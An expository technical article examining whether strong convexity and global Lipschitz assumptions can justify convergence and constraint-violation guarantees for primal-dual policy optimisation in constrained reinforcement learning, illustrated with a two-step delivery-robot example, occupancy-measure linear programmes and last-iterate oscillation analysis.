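# Whether strong convexity and global Lipschitz assumptions can be justified for policy optimisation in reinforcement learning

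## What the two assumptions say and why constrained optimisation uses them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step it observes a state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. In safety work, each step also has a cost, a second number that measures harm or risk, such as a collision, an overworked motor or a harmful answer from a language model. The program should then learn to collect a lot of reward while keeping the cost under a limit.

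Many training methods have been proven to make this happen, but many of the proofs need two assumptions about reward and cost as functions of the numbers that training adjusts. Strong convexity requires a function to curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. A global Lipschitz condition requires one limit on how fast the function changes to hold everywhere. Neural networks generally satisfy neither, so it is unclear how far the proofs apply to the systems people train.

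### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers behind the rule, such as the weights of a neural network. A reward t steps ahead counts with weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected return R(θ) is the average discounted sum of rewards under the policy, and the expected cost C(θ) is the same average for costs. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy with the highest R(θ) among those with C(θ) ≤ d, where d is the limit. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.)

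Papers use different sign conventions. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the negative of the return, so "convex" is always the favourable case. We follow that convention and define f(θ) = −R(θ) and g(θ) = C(θ) − d, so the problem is to minimise f subject to g ≤ 0.

The standard approach puts a price on the constraint. The Lagrangian is

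ℒ(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ g(θ), with λ ≥ 0,

and the price λ is the multiplier. Training alternates between a gradient step that lowers ℒ in θ and a step that raises λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it (never below zero) when there is slack. Why not fix the price in advance? Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried that on simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 left the humanoid robot at 28.5%, over the limit. The same multiplier pushed a running robot called HalfCheetah down to 13.9% and its reward from about 2,990 to roughly zero.

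For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, the dual function q(λ) = min over θ of ℒ(θ, λ) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian. The constraint term in ℒ is zero or negative at any policy that satisfies the constraints, so q(λ) is at most the optimum of the constrained problem. The duality gap is the difference between that optimum and the largest value of q(λ). If the gap is zero and some multiplier λ⋆ attains this largest value, the constrained solution θ⋆ also minimises ℒ(θ, λ⋆). Both hold for convex problems under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy satisfy every constraint strictly.

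### Four definitions, and three claims that share a word

*Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) gives the definitions. Each condition must hold for all points x and y, and for all t between 0 and 1 where t appears.

- Convex: f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y). The chord between two points of the graph never runs below the graph.
- μ-strongly convex, for a fixed μ > 0: f(tx + (1−t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1−t) f(y) − (μ/2) t(1−t)‖x−y‖². Equivalently, f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖² is still convex.
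- L-Lipschitz: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x−y‖.
- β-smooth: f has a gradient, and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x−y‖.

For a function with second derivatives, strong convexity means that the curvature is at least μ in every direction, and smoothness means that its absolute value is at most β. The Lipschitz condition means that the gradient's length is at most L.

"Lipschitz" can refer to several different conditions. A proof may need the objective to be Lipschitz in the parameters, so that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in return, or it may need the gradient to be Lipschitz in the parameters, which is called smoothness. Neither condition implies the other. The function θ² is smooth with β = 2, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without limit. The function |θ| is Lipschitz because its slope never exceeds 1 in size, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at zero. *Last-Iterate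 Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the two conditions separately, which is good practice.

A network can also be Lipschitz in its input, meaning that for fixed weights a small change in the observed state makes a small change in the output. This property describes robustness to sensor noise and has no direct bearing on training. The simplest network, w·x, is Lipschitz in x with constant |w| for each weight w, but no single constant works for all weights.

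Other papers use different Lipschitz assumptions. For safe language-model training, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) assumes that the logarithm of the policy is Lipschitz in the parameters. This bounds the KL divergence between two policies (a measure of how much their probability distributions differ) by the Lipschitz constant L times the distance between their parameters. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) instead assumes that the value of an action is Lipschitz in the action itself, and this condition does not involve the parameters. Checking a Lipschitz assumption therefore requires first identifying which function and which variable it concerns.

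### From a small training error to a small violation

The most familiar benefit is speed. Gradient descent repeats θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (1/β)∇f(θₜ). Smoothness guarantees that a step of this size does not overshoot, and strong convexity guarantees that the gradient is still sizeable whenever θ is far from the best point. Put together, as Garrigos and Gower prove, they give

‖θₜ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (1 − μ/β)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ⋆‖².

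About 46 steps are enough to shrink the squared distance a hundredfold when μ/β = 0.1, and about 461 are enough when μ/β = 0.01. If f is convex but not strongly convex, the guarantee is weaker because it bounds only the error in the value of f, which falls like 1/t, and gives no rate at which θ approaches a solution.

For the Lagrangian it is enough that f is strongly convex and g is convex. A lemma in *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) confirms that ℒ then keeps the same μ for every λ ≥ 0, while its smoothness constant grows to that of f plus λ times that of g. A higher price therefore calls for smaller steps. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulated driving task. With the multiplier fixed at 1 a learning rate of 0.0006 did better than 0.0003, and with the multiplier at 5 the order reversed. (Nobody had shown that Lagrangian to be strongly convex. The advice about step sizes seems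 to survive the failure of the assumptions better than the guarantees do.)

Strong convexity also tames the price adjustment. Each λ now has exactly one minimiser θ(λ), the dual function is differentiable, and its slope at λ is simply g(θ(λ)), the amount by which that policy exceeds or undershoots the limit. How fast can this slope change? Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Samples Importance*, derive the answer by applying strong convexity at two prices, λ and λ′, and adding the inequalities:

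μ‖θ(λ) − θ(λ′)‖² ≤ (λ − λ′)(g(θ(λ′)) − g(θ(λ))).

If g is L-Lipschitz, the right side is at most L|λ − λ′| times the distance between the two minimisers. Dividing by that distance shows that the minimiser moves by at most (L/μ)|λ − λ′|, so a small change in the multiplier λ produces a small change in behaviour. The slope of the dual function therefore changes by at most (L²/μ)|λ − λ′|, which means the dual function is smooth with constant L²/μ. Their setting is supervised learning, and they assume convexity in the network's predictions, not its weights, but the algebra is the same.

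The most important benefit for safety is that the assumptions turn a bound on optimisation error into a bound on constraint violation. Suppose training ends at a policy θ̂ whose Lagrangian value, at the optimal multiplier λ⋆, is within ε of the minimum.

1. ℒ(·, λ⋆) is strongly convex, so it has one minimiser. That minimiser is the constrained solution θ⋆, as the proof in *Everywhere Learning* (2026) spells out.
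2. At θ⋆ the gradient of ℒ vanishes, so strong convexity gives (μ/2)‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ ε, that is, ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).
3. The solution satisfies g(θ⋆) ≤ 0 and g is L-Lipschitz, so g(θ̂) ≤ L√(2ε/μ).

With ε = 0.005 and L = 10, the excess cost is at most 1 when μ = 1 and at most 10 when μ = 0.01. Chen and colleagues set a cost limit of 10 in their experiments, so the first bound is useful on that scale, while the second would allow a policy to incur twice the permitted cost. Because the bound grows with the square root of ε, reducing it from 10 to 1 requires ε to be a hundred times smaller, or 0.00005. The chain is also tight. For f(θ) = θ²/2 and g(θ) = 1 − θ, the solution is θ⋆ = 1 with λ⋆ = 1, and a gap of ε on the low side of θ⋆ produces a violation of exactly √(2ε).

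λ⋆ is unknown during training, but Boero and colleagues also bound the error from using another multiplier. If the dual value at the current multiplier is δ below the best dual value, the exact minimiser at that multiplier violates the constraint by at most L√(2δ/μ), plus terms for sampling and for the limits of the network.

Without strong convexity, a point can minimise the Lagrangian exactly at the optimal multiplier and still violate the constraint. For example, when minimising −x over the interval from 0 to 2, subject to x ≤ 1, the optimal multiplier is 1, and with that multiplier the Lagrangian equals −1 for every x. The point x = 2 therefore has zero optimisation error but violates the constraint by 1. Linear problems in general behave this way. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) starts from the same difficulty, that a good approximation of the optimal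 value need not come with a policy that satisfies the constraints. Its remedy relies on assumptions about the curvature of the dual function.

### Two elementary limits

The assumptions are therefore useful, but some combinations of them are impossible on an unbounded parameter space, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

The first limit concerns a function φ that is both μ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz. Abronin, Gasnikov and Dvinskikh (2026), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints*, dispose of it in a line. Pick any point x and walk a distance t from it in two opposite directions, ±v, where v has length 1. Strong convexity gives

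φ(x + tv) + φ(x − tv) − 2φ(x) ≥ μt²,

while the Lipschitz condition caps the left side at 2Lt. Once t exceeds 2L/μ the two statements contradict each other. No such function exists on the whole space. The gradient can still be Lipschitz, as it is for any quadratic, and both properties can hold on a bounded set. The observation is not new: *Tight Dimension Independent Lower Bound on the Expected Convergence Rate* (2018) has the same point about proofs for stochastic gradient descent that assumed strong convexity together with bounded gradients.

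This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the two assumptions apply to different functions. The argument from ε to constraint violation needs the Lagrangian to be strongly convex and the constraint to be Lipschitz. The example with objective θ²/2 and constraint function 1 − θ meets both requirements on the whole real line.

The second limit is the serious one for reinforcement learning. A convex function on all of parameter space that is bounded above must be constant. ProofWiki's *Differentiable Bounded Convex Real Function is Constant* gives a version for differentiable functions of one variable, but the argument needs no derivatives. Suppose φ(a) < φ(b). Continue along the straight line from a through b to the point c = a + t(b − a), with t > 1. Then b lies between a and c, and convexity gives φ(b) ≤ (1 − 1/t)φ(a) + (1/t)φ(c). Rearranged, this reads

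φ(c) ≥ φ(a) + t(φ(b) − φ(a)),

and the right side grows without limit as t grows. A ceiling on φ is therefore impossible unless φ(a) = φ(b) for every pair of points.

If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return lies between −100 and 100 whatever the weights are, and so does f = −R. If f were convex over all weights, every setting of the weights would earn the same return and there would be nothing to learn. The same goes for the expected cost, and for the Lagrangian with any fixed multiplier. The argument holds for any choice of network, since it uses only the bound on rewards and the fact that weights can be any real numbers. It doesn't apply to problems with unbounded costs, such as the quadratic costs common in control engineering, though these may fail to be convex for other reasons.

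Chen and colleagues assume that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in θ, that its gradient is Lipschitz and that the Lagrangian itself is Lipschitz. They define the dual function as the minimum of the Lagrangian over all real parameter vectors, but no function can be both strongly convex and Lipschitz over that whole space. They acknowledge that strong convexity generally fails in reinforcement learning, appeal to convexity near a local minimum, and say that they chose the stronger assumption to keep the exposition simple. Their theorem on the multiplier takes the error of each policy update as given. They use strong convexity to bound that error and choose the learning rates.

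Six years earlier, Tessler and colleagues wrote that convexity might ensure convergence to the optimal solution, but "in practice constraints are non-convex and such assumptions do not hold". They made the weaker assumptions that values are bounded and that every local minimum of the expected cost is a policy that satisfies the constraint. Under the second assumption, increasing the penalty for violating the constraint cannot leave the policy stuck at a local minimum of the cost that violates it. They proved convergence to a locally optimal policy that satisfies the constraint, but did not guarantee that its reward is close to the best possible. The second assumption still covers the whole cost landscape, and checking it for a real network looks about as hard as checking convexity. In their six robot tasks with the 25% torque limit, three of the trained policies finished slightly over the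 limit, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

### Where the assumptions can still hold

The remaining options are to restrict the region, add a regulariser, or change the variables. A toy problem shows the drawbacks of the first two. Suppose a policy makes a single decision between a good action with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and picks the good action with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The objective f(θ) = −σ(θ) is Lipschitz and smooth on the whole line, but it is convex for θ > 0 and concave for θ < 0.

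On the interval from 1 to 3, f is strongly convex with μ ≈ 0.041, and the best policy picks the good action 95% of the time. Extending the interval to 5 raises that to 99.3% but lowers μ to about 0.0066, which worsens the violation bound. Tessler and colleagues use projection to keep their parameters in a bounded convex set, and bounded weights are a common defence of the assumptions for large networks. Boundedness removes the contradiction between the two assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee strong convexity. For example, the toy objective is still concave on the interval from −3 to −1.

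A regulariser is an extra term, usually a multiple of ‖θ‖², that supplies the missing curvature. Adding (μ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex function makes it μ-strongly convex. A non-convex function first needs enough of it to cancel the worst downward curvature, and adding that much may change the problem. In the toy problem the worst curvature is about −0.096, so adding 0.05θ² just suffices and leaves μ ≈ 0.004. The minimiser of the sum is near θ = 1.5, where the policy picks the good action only 82% of the time, whereas in the original problem that probability can get arbitrarily close to 1. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* uses the idea more carefully, adding the curvature in the action, but it still only guarantees fast convergence to a neighbourhood of the regularised problem's solutions.

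The change of variables is the most interesting option, because a policy has more than one description. The parameters θ are what training adjusts. The action probabilities π(a|s) are what the network computes from them. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each pair of state and action,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1 − γ, and the cost has the same form. Both are linear in ρ but not necessarily convex in π or θ. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this linearity to prove that the duality gap is zero when rewards are bounded, Slater's condition holds and the policy is unrestricted.

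A network can represent only some policies, so going back to θ introduces an error. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network matches a policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state (summing the absolute differences over actions), it matches the occupancy measure to within ε/(1 − γ). Converting occupancies to expected cost divides the error by 1 − γ again. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, costs lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.001. The two occupancy measures then differ by at most 0.1 in total. Each sums to 1, so at most 0.05 of the weight can move from low-cost state-action pairs to high-cost ones, and the expected cost changes by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

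## A small constrained decision problem with tabular policies

Two decisions are enough to break convexity, even without a neural network. Suppose a delivery robot can go around a building site or take a shortcut through it, and takes the shortcut with probability p. Halfway through it meets a group of workers. It then either waits or, with probability q, pushes past them, which always injures someone. The probability of harm is pq, and the limit is 0.25. Each of the two risky actions earns a reward of 1 and the cautious ones earn nothing, so the return is p + pq. (The episode ends after two steps, so there is no discounting.)

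As a minimisation problem, this has f = −p − pq and g = pq − 0.25. The best safe policy always takes the shortcut and pushes past with probability 0.25, for a return of 1.25. Policies like this are tabular, meaning they store a separate number for each state and action. The parameters p and q are also the action probabilities, so any trouble with convexity comes from the decision problem itself.

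### Two safe policies with an unsafe average

The policies (p, q) = (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both cause harm with probability 0.25, which is the highest probability that counts as safe. Their average, (0.625, 0.625), causes harm with probability 0.39, so it is unsafe. A convex set contains the average of any two of its members, so the set of safe policies is not convex.

The Hessian of pq, its matrix of second derivatives, has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Its eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so pq is not convex. The function curves upward when p and q rise together and downward when one rises as the other falls. The line between the two safe policies runs in the downward-curving direction, so harm is higher in the middle than at either end. The Hessian of f is the same matrix with its sign reversed, so f is not convex either.

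*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a lemma that there is a constrained problem in which the return is not concave in the policy parameters and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint is not convex. The lemma establishes only that such a problem exists. The cause is that probabilities multiply along a path and products are generally not convex, and the robot example suggests that this is common.

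Averaging occupancy measures gives a different result. With no discounting, the occupancy of an action is the probability of taking it, so we can describe the robot's behaviour by x = p for the shortcut and h = pq for pushing past. We can recover the policy from these as p = x and q = h/x.

| | p | q | x | h (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safe policy | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second safe policy | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
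| Average of the probabilities | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| Average of the occupancies | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The average of the occupancies is the occupancy of the policy (0.625, 0.4), which is safe. Under this policy, robots push past less often because most of the robots that reach the workers follow the first policy, under which they usually wait.

### The linear programme over occupancy measures

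In these variables the robot's problem is to minimise −x − h subject to 0 ≤ h ≤ x ≤ 1 and h ≤ 0.25. Every expression is linear. The same holds for any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Let ν(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s|s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The programme is

minimise −(1/(1−γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,
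- Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1−γ) ν(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s, where the last sum runs over s′ and a′,
- (1/(1−γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.

The second condition requires the frequency of being in a state to equal the frequency of starting there plus the frequency of arriving from elsewhere. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state the same programme, apart from scaling and sign. They also give the rule for reading off the policy, which divides ρ(s, a) by its total over the actions in state s. They point out that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one only on the states the process can reach. For example, if the robot never takes the shortcut, x and h are both zero whatever q is.

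*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the programme's solution has no safety margin whenever every policy with the highest unconstrained return breaks the limit. If a constrained optimum had slack, mixing its occupancy measure with a little of that of an unsafe, higher-return policy would, by linearity, give a policy that is still safe and has a higher return, which is a contradiction. The optimum therefore lies exactly on the limit, as with the robot's 0.25, and any error in the wrong direction violates the constraint.

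A linear function is convex but has zero curvature, so it is never strongly convex. The change of variables therefore removes the false minima but not the other problem from the first section, that a small Lagrangian error does not imply a small constraint violation.

### Zero duality gap

Both facts are visible in the robot's dual function, written D(λ) here because q already denotes a probability. D(λ) is the lowest value of −x − h + λ(h − 0.25). For λ ≤ 1, the minimum is at x = h = 1 and D(λ) = −2 + 0.75λ. For λ ≥ 1, it is at x = 1, h = 0 and D(λ) = −1 − 0.25λ. D is largest at λ⋆ = 1, where it equals −1.25, the negative of the best safe return. The duality gap is so zero, even though f and g are not convex in p and q.

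Paternain and colleagues prove this in general by considering the best achievable return as a function of the limit d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of another policy, which satisfies the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns. The function is therefore concave, and by a classical theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together imply a zero duality gap. For the robot, the function is 1 + d, and its slope, 1, is the multiplier.

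Slater's condition also keeps the multiplier λ⋆ finite. Ding and colleagues show that λ⋆ is at most the return a strictly safe policy gives up, divided by that policy's slack. The policy of taking the shortcut and never pushing past gives up 0.25 in return and has slack 0.25, so the bound is 1, which is the exact value of λ⋆.

But a zero gap means only that the optimal values match, and a policy that minimises the Lagrangian may still not solve the constrained problem. At λ⋆ = 1 the robot's Lagrangian is −x − 0.25, so every policy that takes the shortcut minimises it, including p = q = 1, which injures someone on every trip. D(λ) also has a kink at λ⋆, where its slope jumps from 0.75 to −0.25, so the slope does not shrink as λ approaches λ⋆.

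For a network that matches every policy to within ε, as in the first section, Paternain and colleagues show that the dual bound on the return falls below the true optimum by at most

(B₀ + B‖λ_ε‖₁) · ε/(1−γ).

B₀ and B bound the reward and the costs, and λ_ε is the vector of multipliers for a slightly tightened problem. If no policy satisfies the tightened constraints, λ_ε is infinite and the bound gives no information. The bound also seems too small for returns that add up over time, because it omits the second factor of 1/(1−γ) described in the first section. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001 and the other constants equal to 1, including that factor raises the bound from 0.2 to 20.

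Even when the dual bound is accurate, a restricted policy class may contain no safe policy that reaches it. Suppose the robot's controller could represent only deterministic policies. The dual bound would still be 1.25, but the best safe policy, taking the shortcut and then waiting, would earn 1.

The convergence theorem in the same paper also assumes that a learning algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best Lagrangian value for every multiplier. Finding that value is a non-convex problem when the variables are network weights. In the paper's experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm solved the inner problem exactly, the gap vanished. When a single policy-gradient step was used instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and when the policy grouped too many grid cells together, the agent couldn't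 learn the task. Paternain and colleagues add that common networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution, so they may not be able to approximate every policy.

### Two ways to add curvature

Entropy measures how random a policy is, so subtracting τ times the entropy from the objective favours more random policies. Belomestny and colleagues report that entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. The robot's policy has entropy equal to that of the first choice plus p times that of the second. A direct calculation with x and h shows that subtracting τ times this entropy adds curvature of at least 2τ in every direction, so the regularised Lagrangian is strongly convex in x and h, with μ = 2τ.

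This restores the violation bound from the first section. Harm equals h, so its Lipschitz constant in these variables is 1, and a policy within ε of the lowest Lagrangian value at the optimal multiplier exceeds the limit by at most √(ε/τ). With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the excess is at most 0.1. The argument uses only curvature in the occupancy measure, so it would apply to a policy with any parameters if its Lagrangian value could be shown to be within ε of the best over all policies. Convexity in θ would have been the usual way to show this.

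The price is bias. With τ = 0.1 the best regularised policy takes the shortcut all but about 0.003% of the time. With τ = 0.5 it takes the shortcut 91% of the time and pushes past 27% of the time, and the return falls from 1.25 to about 1.16. (Language-model training often uses a relative of this term, a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model.)

The other way to force convexity is to add a quadratic penalty on the parameters, and for the robot a small one is enough. The Lagrangian's Hessian in p and q has eigenvalues ±(λ − 1), so adding (m/2)(p² + q²) makes the Lagrangian strongly convex whenever m exceeds |λ − 1|. Setting m = 1.05 is therefore enough for every multiplier from 0 to 2. The constrained solution stays at (1, 0.25), though its multiplier changes to about 0.74. So in this small problem, with the probabilities themselves as parameters, both assumptions hold once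 the penalty is added.

Practical policies rarely store probabilities directly. A softmax policy stores a score θ for each state and action, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^θ. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) gives a general formula for the smoothness constant of such policies. For an ordinary reward between 0 and 1 and one free score per state and action, the constant is about 8/(1−γ)³, or 8 million at γ = 0.99.

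A penalty of 4 million times ‖θ‖² would therefore certainly cancel the downward curvature, but it would also prevent almost all learning. Returns differ by at most 100, so the minimiser can't be more than 0.005 from θ = 0, where all actions are equally likely. With two actions, the better one would get a probability of at most 50.1%.

That constant is a worst-case bound, and real problems may need far less. Even in the single-choice problem of the first section, though, the smallest sufficient penalty held the good action to 82%. (A penalty on the violation instead of the parameters leads to the augmented Lagrangian, which aims for curvature only near an optimum.)

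### Gradient domination in place of convexity

Gradient descent doesn't strictly need convexity. It needs the gradient to stay large while the policy is far from the best. Gradient domination states this as

‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ α (f(θ) − f⋆), with α > 0,

where f⋆ is the lowest value. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition has the squared gradient on the left. Either one rules out false minima. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, cover both, and allow an additive error on top. They require the condition of the Lagrangian, uniformly over multipliers. This is less demanding than it sounds, because the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is the return for a modified reward. If a class of policies has the property for every reward, it has it for every Lagrangian.

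Tabular policies have the property when training visits enough states. The proof starts from an identity that Ding and colleagues quote, in which the current policy's shortfall is an average of the improvements available in each state, weighted by how often the *best* policy visits that state. The gradient weights the same improvements by how often the *current* policy visits, so the constant α must account for the ratio between the two. Since the current policy visits a state at least as often as episodes start there, proofs use the ratio of the best policy's visits to the starting probability, called the distribution-mismatch constant.

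The robot example shows what happens when it is infinite. Without the constraint, if taking the shortcut gives a reward of −0.1 and pushing past the workers still gives 1, the return is pq − 0.1p. The best policy is (1, 1), with a return of 0.9. At (0, 0), the slope in p is −0.1, and the slope in q is zero because the robot never meets the workers, so training stops there with a return of 0. If a tenth of the training episodes start next to the workers, the slope in q at that point becomes 0.1. Training then increases q, and once q is large enough, taking the shortcut increases the return.

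In real safety problems the rarely visited states are often the dangerous ones, and starting episodes there may be possible only in a simulator.

The constants are also large. For policies that store probabilities directly, Ding and colleagues bound the average error after T steps by a multiple of

|S||A| / ((1−γ)⁶ T^(1/4))

times the square of the mismatch constant, where |S| and |A| count the states and actions. At γ = 0.99 the factor (1−γ)⁻⁶ is a trillion, and halving the error takes 16 times as many steps. The theorem also needs a starting policy whose return is at least that of the constrained optimum.

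For softmax scores the situation is more delicate. In the single-choice problem the shortfall is 1 − σ(θ) and the gradient has size σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)), so their ratio is σ(θ), the probability of the good action. It is positive everywhere, but it has no positive lower bound. A policy that has almost ruled out the good action gets almost no signal to bring it back. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show how bad this can get over a long horizon. With step size η, softmax policy gradient can need

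(1/η) |S|^(2^Ω(1/(1−γ)))

iterations, where Ω hides a constant factor. The exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1−γ). The result holds with exact gradients, a benign initial policy and a starting distribution that keeps the mismatch constant moderate. A proof of eventual convergence is therefore compatible with never getting there in practice.

Li and colleagues suggest changing the update rule or adding regularisation. Ding and colleagues change the rule: they use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In the tabular softmax case the state frequencies cancel, and each score simply rises in proportion to how much better its action is than average. The mismatch constant and the numbers of states and actions drop out. If some policy has slack ξ, the average violation is then at most

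(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T).

With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, getting this bound down to 1 on the scale from 0 to 100 takes 3.6 billion updates with exact gradients. The bound applies only to an average, which matters more for safety than the number of updates.

### Why the last policy can be unsafe

Fix p = 1 in the robot problem and let training adjust only h and λ. The Lagrangian becomes

ℒ = (λ − 1)(h − 0.25) − 1.25,

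which is bilinear, meaning linear in each variable when the other is fixed. The slope in h depends only on λ, and the slope in λ depends only on h. When harm exceeds the limit, the price rises. It keeps rising until harm is back at 0.25, by which time the price is too high and harm overshoots downward. The price then falls, and the cycle starts again.

With alternating updates of step size 0.1, starting from h = 0.45 and λ = 1, harm swings between about 0.05 and 0.45 in cycles of roughly 63 steps and never settles. With simultaneous updates, each step moves h and λ about 0.5% further from the solution, until they reach their limits. Harm averages 0.25 over whole cycles of the alternating version, so a guarantee on average harm holds, but the policy at the final step may cause harm almost twice as often as allowed.

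The theorem of Ding and colleagues is of this kind. It averages the violation over all T policies before discarding negative values, so slack in some policies cancels excess in others. It covers a mixture policy, which stores every policy produced in training and draws one at random for each deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that any single policy drawn may badly violate the constraints. When they ran the method of Ding and colleagues on a problem with one state and two actions, its policies oscillated.

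A mixture that picks (1, 1) a quarter of the time and (1, 0) otherwise earns 1.25 and causes harm with probability 0.25, so it is formally optimal and safe. But if an operator draws once per robot, a quarter of the fleet injures someone on every trip. In a tabular problem, averaging the occupancies recovers the single policy (1, 0.25), but averaging network weights does not recover an equivalent policy.

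A guarantee for the last iterate requires damping the cycle. Montenegro and colleagues subtract (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian, which makes it strongly concave in the multiplier. Maximising over λ then leaves f plus (1/2ω) times the squared violation to minimise, so the damped method is a quadratic penalty method. For the robot it settles at harm 0.25 + ω. With ω = 0.1 and the same step size, the swings halve about every 140 steps, but harm ends at 0.35. Reducing ω to 0.01 lowers the final harm to 0.26, but each halving then takes about 1,400 steps. Montenegro and colleagues note that tightening the limit in advance can compensate for the excess harm, though the right amount depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

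Their theorem assumes gradient domination and covers several constraints and continuous actions. Lu and colleagues list the 2024 version with the caveat that its rate for tabular policies depends on potentially unbounded constants. The softmax example above shows where such a constant comes from.

Lu and colleagues add entropy to the policy's objective, which gives each multiplier one best policy and removes the kink from the dual function. They also regularise the multiplier. Most earlier last-iterate results required every state to have a positive starting probability, but theirs do not. Their best method with one policy update per multiplier update needs a number of updates that grows like 1/ε^3.5 to reach error ε, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 3,200 times as many. Solving the inner problem accurately at each multiplier value reduces the growth to 1/ε², even counting the inner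 policy updates.

### Hidden convexity and the map back to parameters

These results do not show when gradient steps in θ can exploit the convexity in ρ. Work on hidden convexity gives a condition on the map from θ to ρ under which they can.

Suppose the objective is convex in ρ, and let ρ⋆ be the best occupancy measure. From the current ρ(θ), move a small fraction t of the way towards ρ⋆ in a straight line. Convexity guarantees that the shortfall Δ = f(θ) − f⋆ drops by at least tΔ. Now translate the new point back into parameters. If the inverse map is Lipschitz with constant M, and no two occupancy measures are further apart than W, the parameters have moved by at most tMW. An improvement of tΔ within a distance of tMW means a slope of at least Δ/(MW). So

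‖∇f(θ)‖ ≥ (f(θ) − f⋆)/(MW),

which is gradient domination with α = 1/(MW). The argument needs the inverse to exist near the current policy, to be Lipschitz, and to cover a short step towards ρ⋆. Wolf and colleagues assume all three.

Researchers have relaxed the setting step by step. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) traces this work back to Zhang and colleagues, who in 2020 proved global convergence for general objectives of the occupancy measure, in a problem without constraints and assuming exact action values. Later work reduced the number of samples needed, and a 2025 method estimates occupancies by maximum likelihood, so its bounds can depend on the complexity of the estimator instead of the number of states. The 2026 paper places its assumption on the environment's transitions rather than on the policy's parameters.

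Wolf and colleagues study how to explore as widely as possible within a cost limit. According to them, the only earlier policy-gradient method for this problem, from 2025, had guarantees only for averages, while theirs has guarantees for the last iterate. Their method adds a penalty of β times the squared violation to the objective, where β here is a weight of order 1/ε. Expected violation and expected loss of exploration both end below ε after about 1/ε⁶ sampled trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms, or a trillion trajectories for ε = 0.01.

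In a grid world, the method did better than this suggests. Over the last 1,000 epochs of ten runs, 92% of the saved policies exceeded the limit by no more than 0.01, compared with 51% for a tuned primal-dual method. The other 8% exceeded it by more. The guarantee covers only the expected violation, so someone still has to check the policy that gets deployed.

The argument depends mostly on the invertibility condition, which an ordinary softmax policy doesn't satisfy because adding the same number to all scores in a state changes θ but not the policy. Wolf and colleagues fix one score per state at zero, keep the others between −R and R, and require every state to have a positive starting probability. They prove that the inverse is Lipschitz under these conditions, but their bound on M grows roughly like e^(2R).

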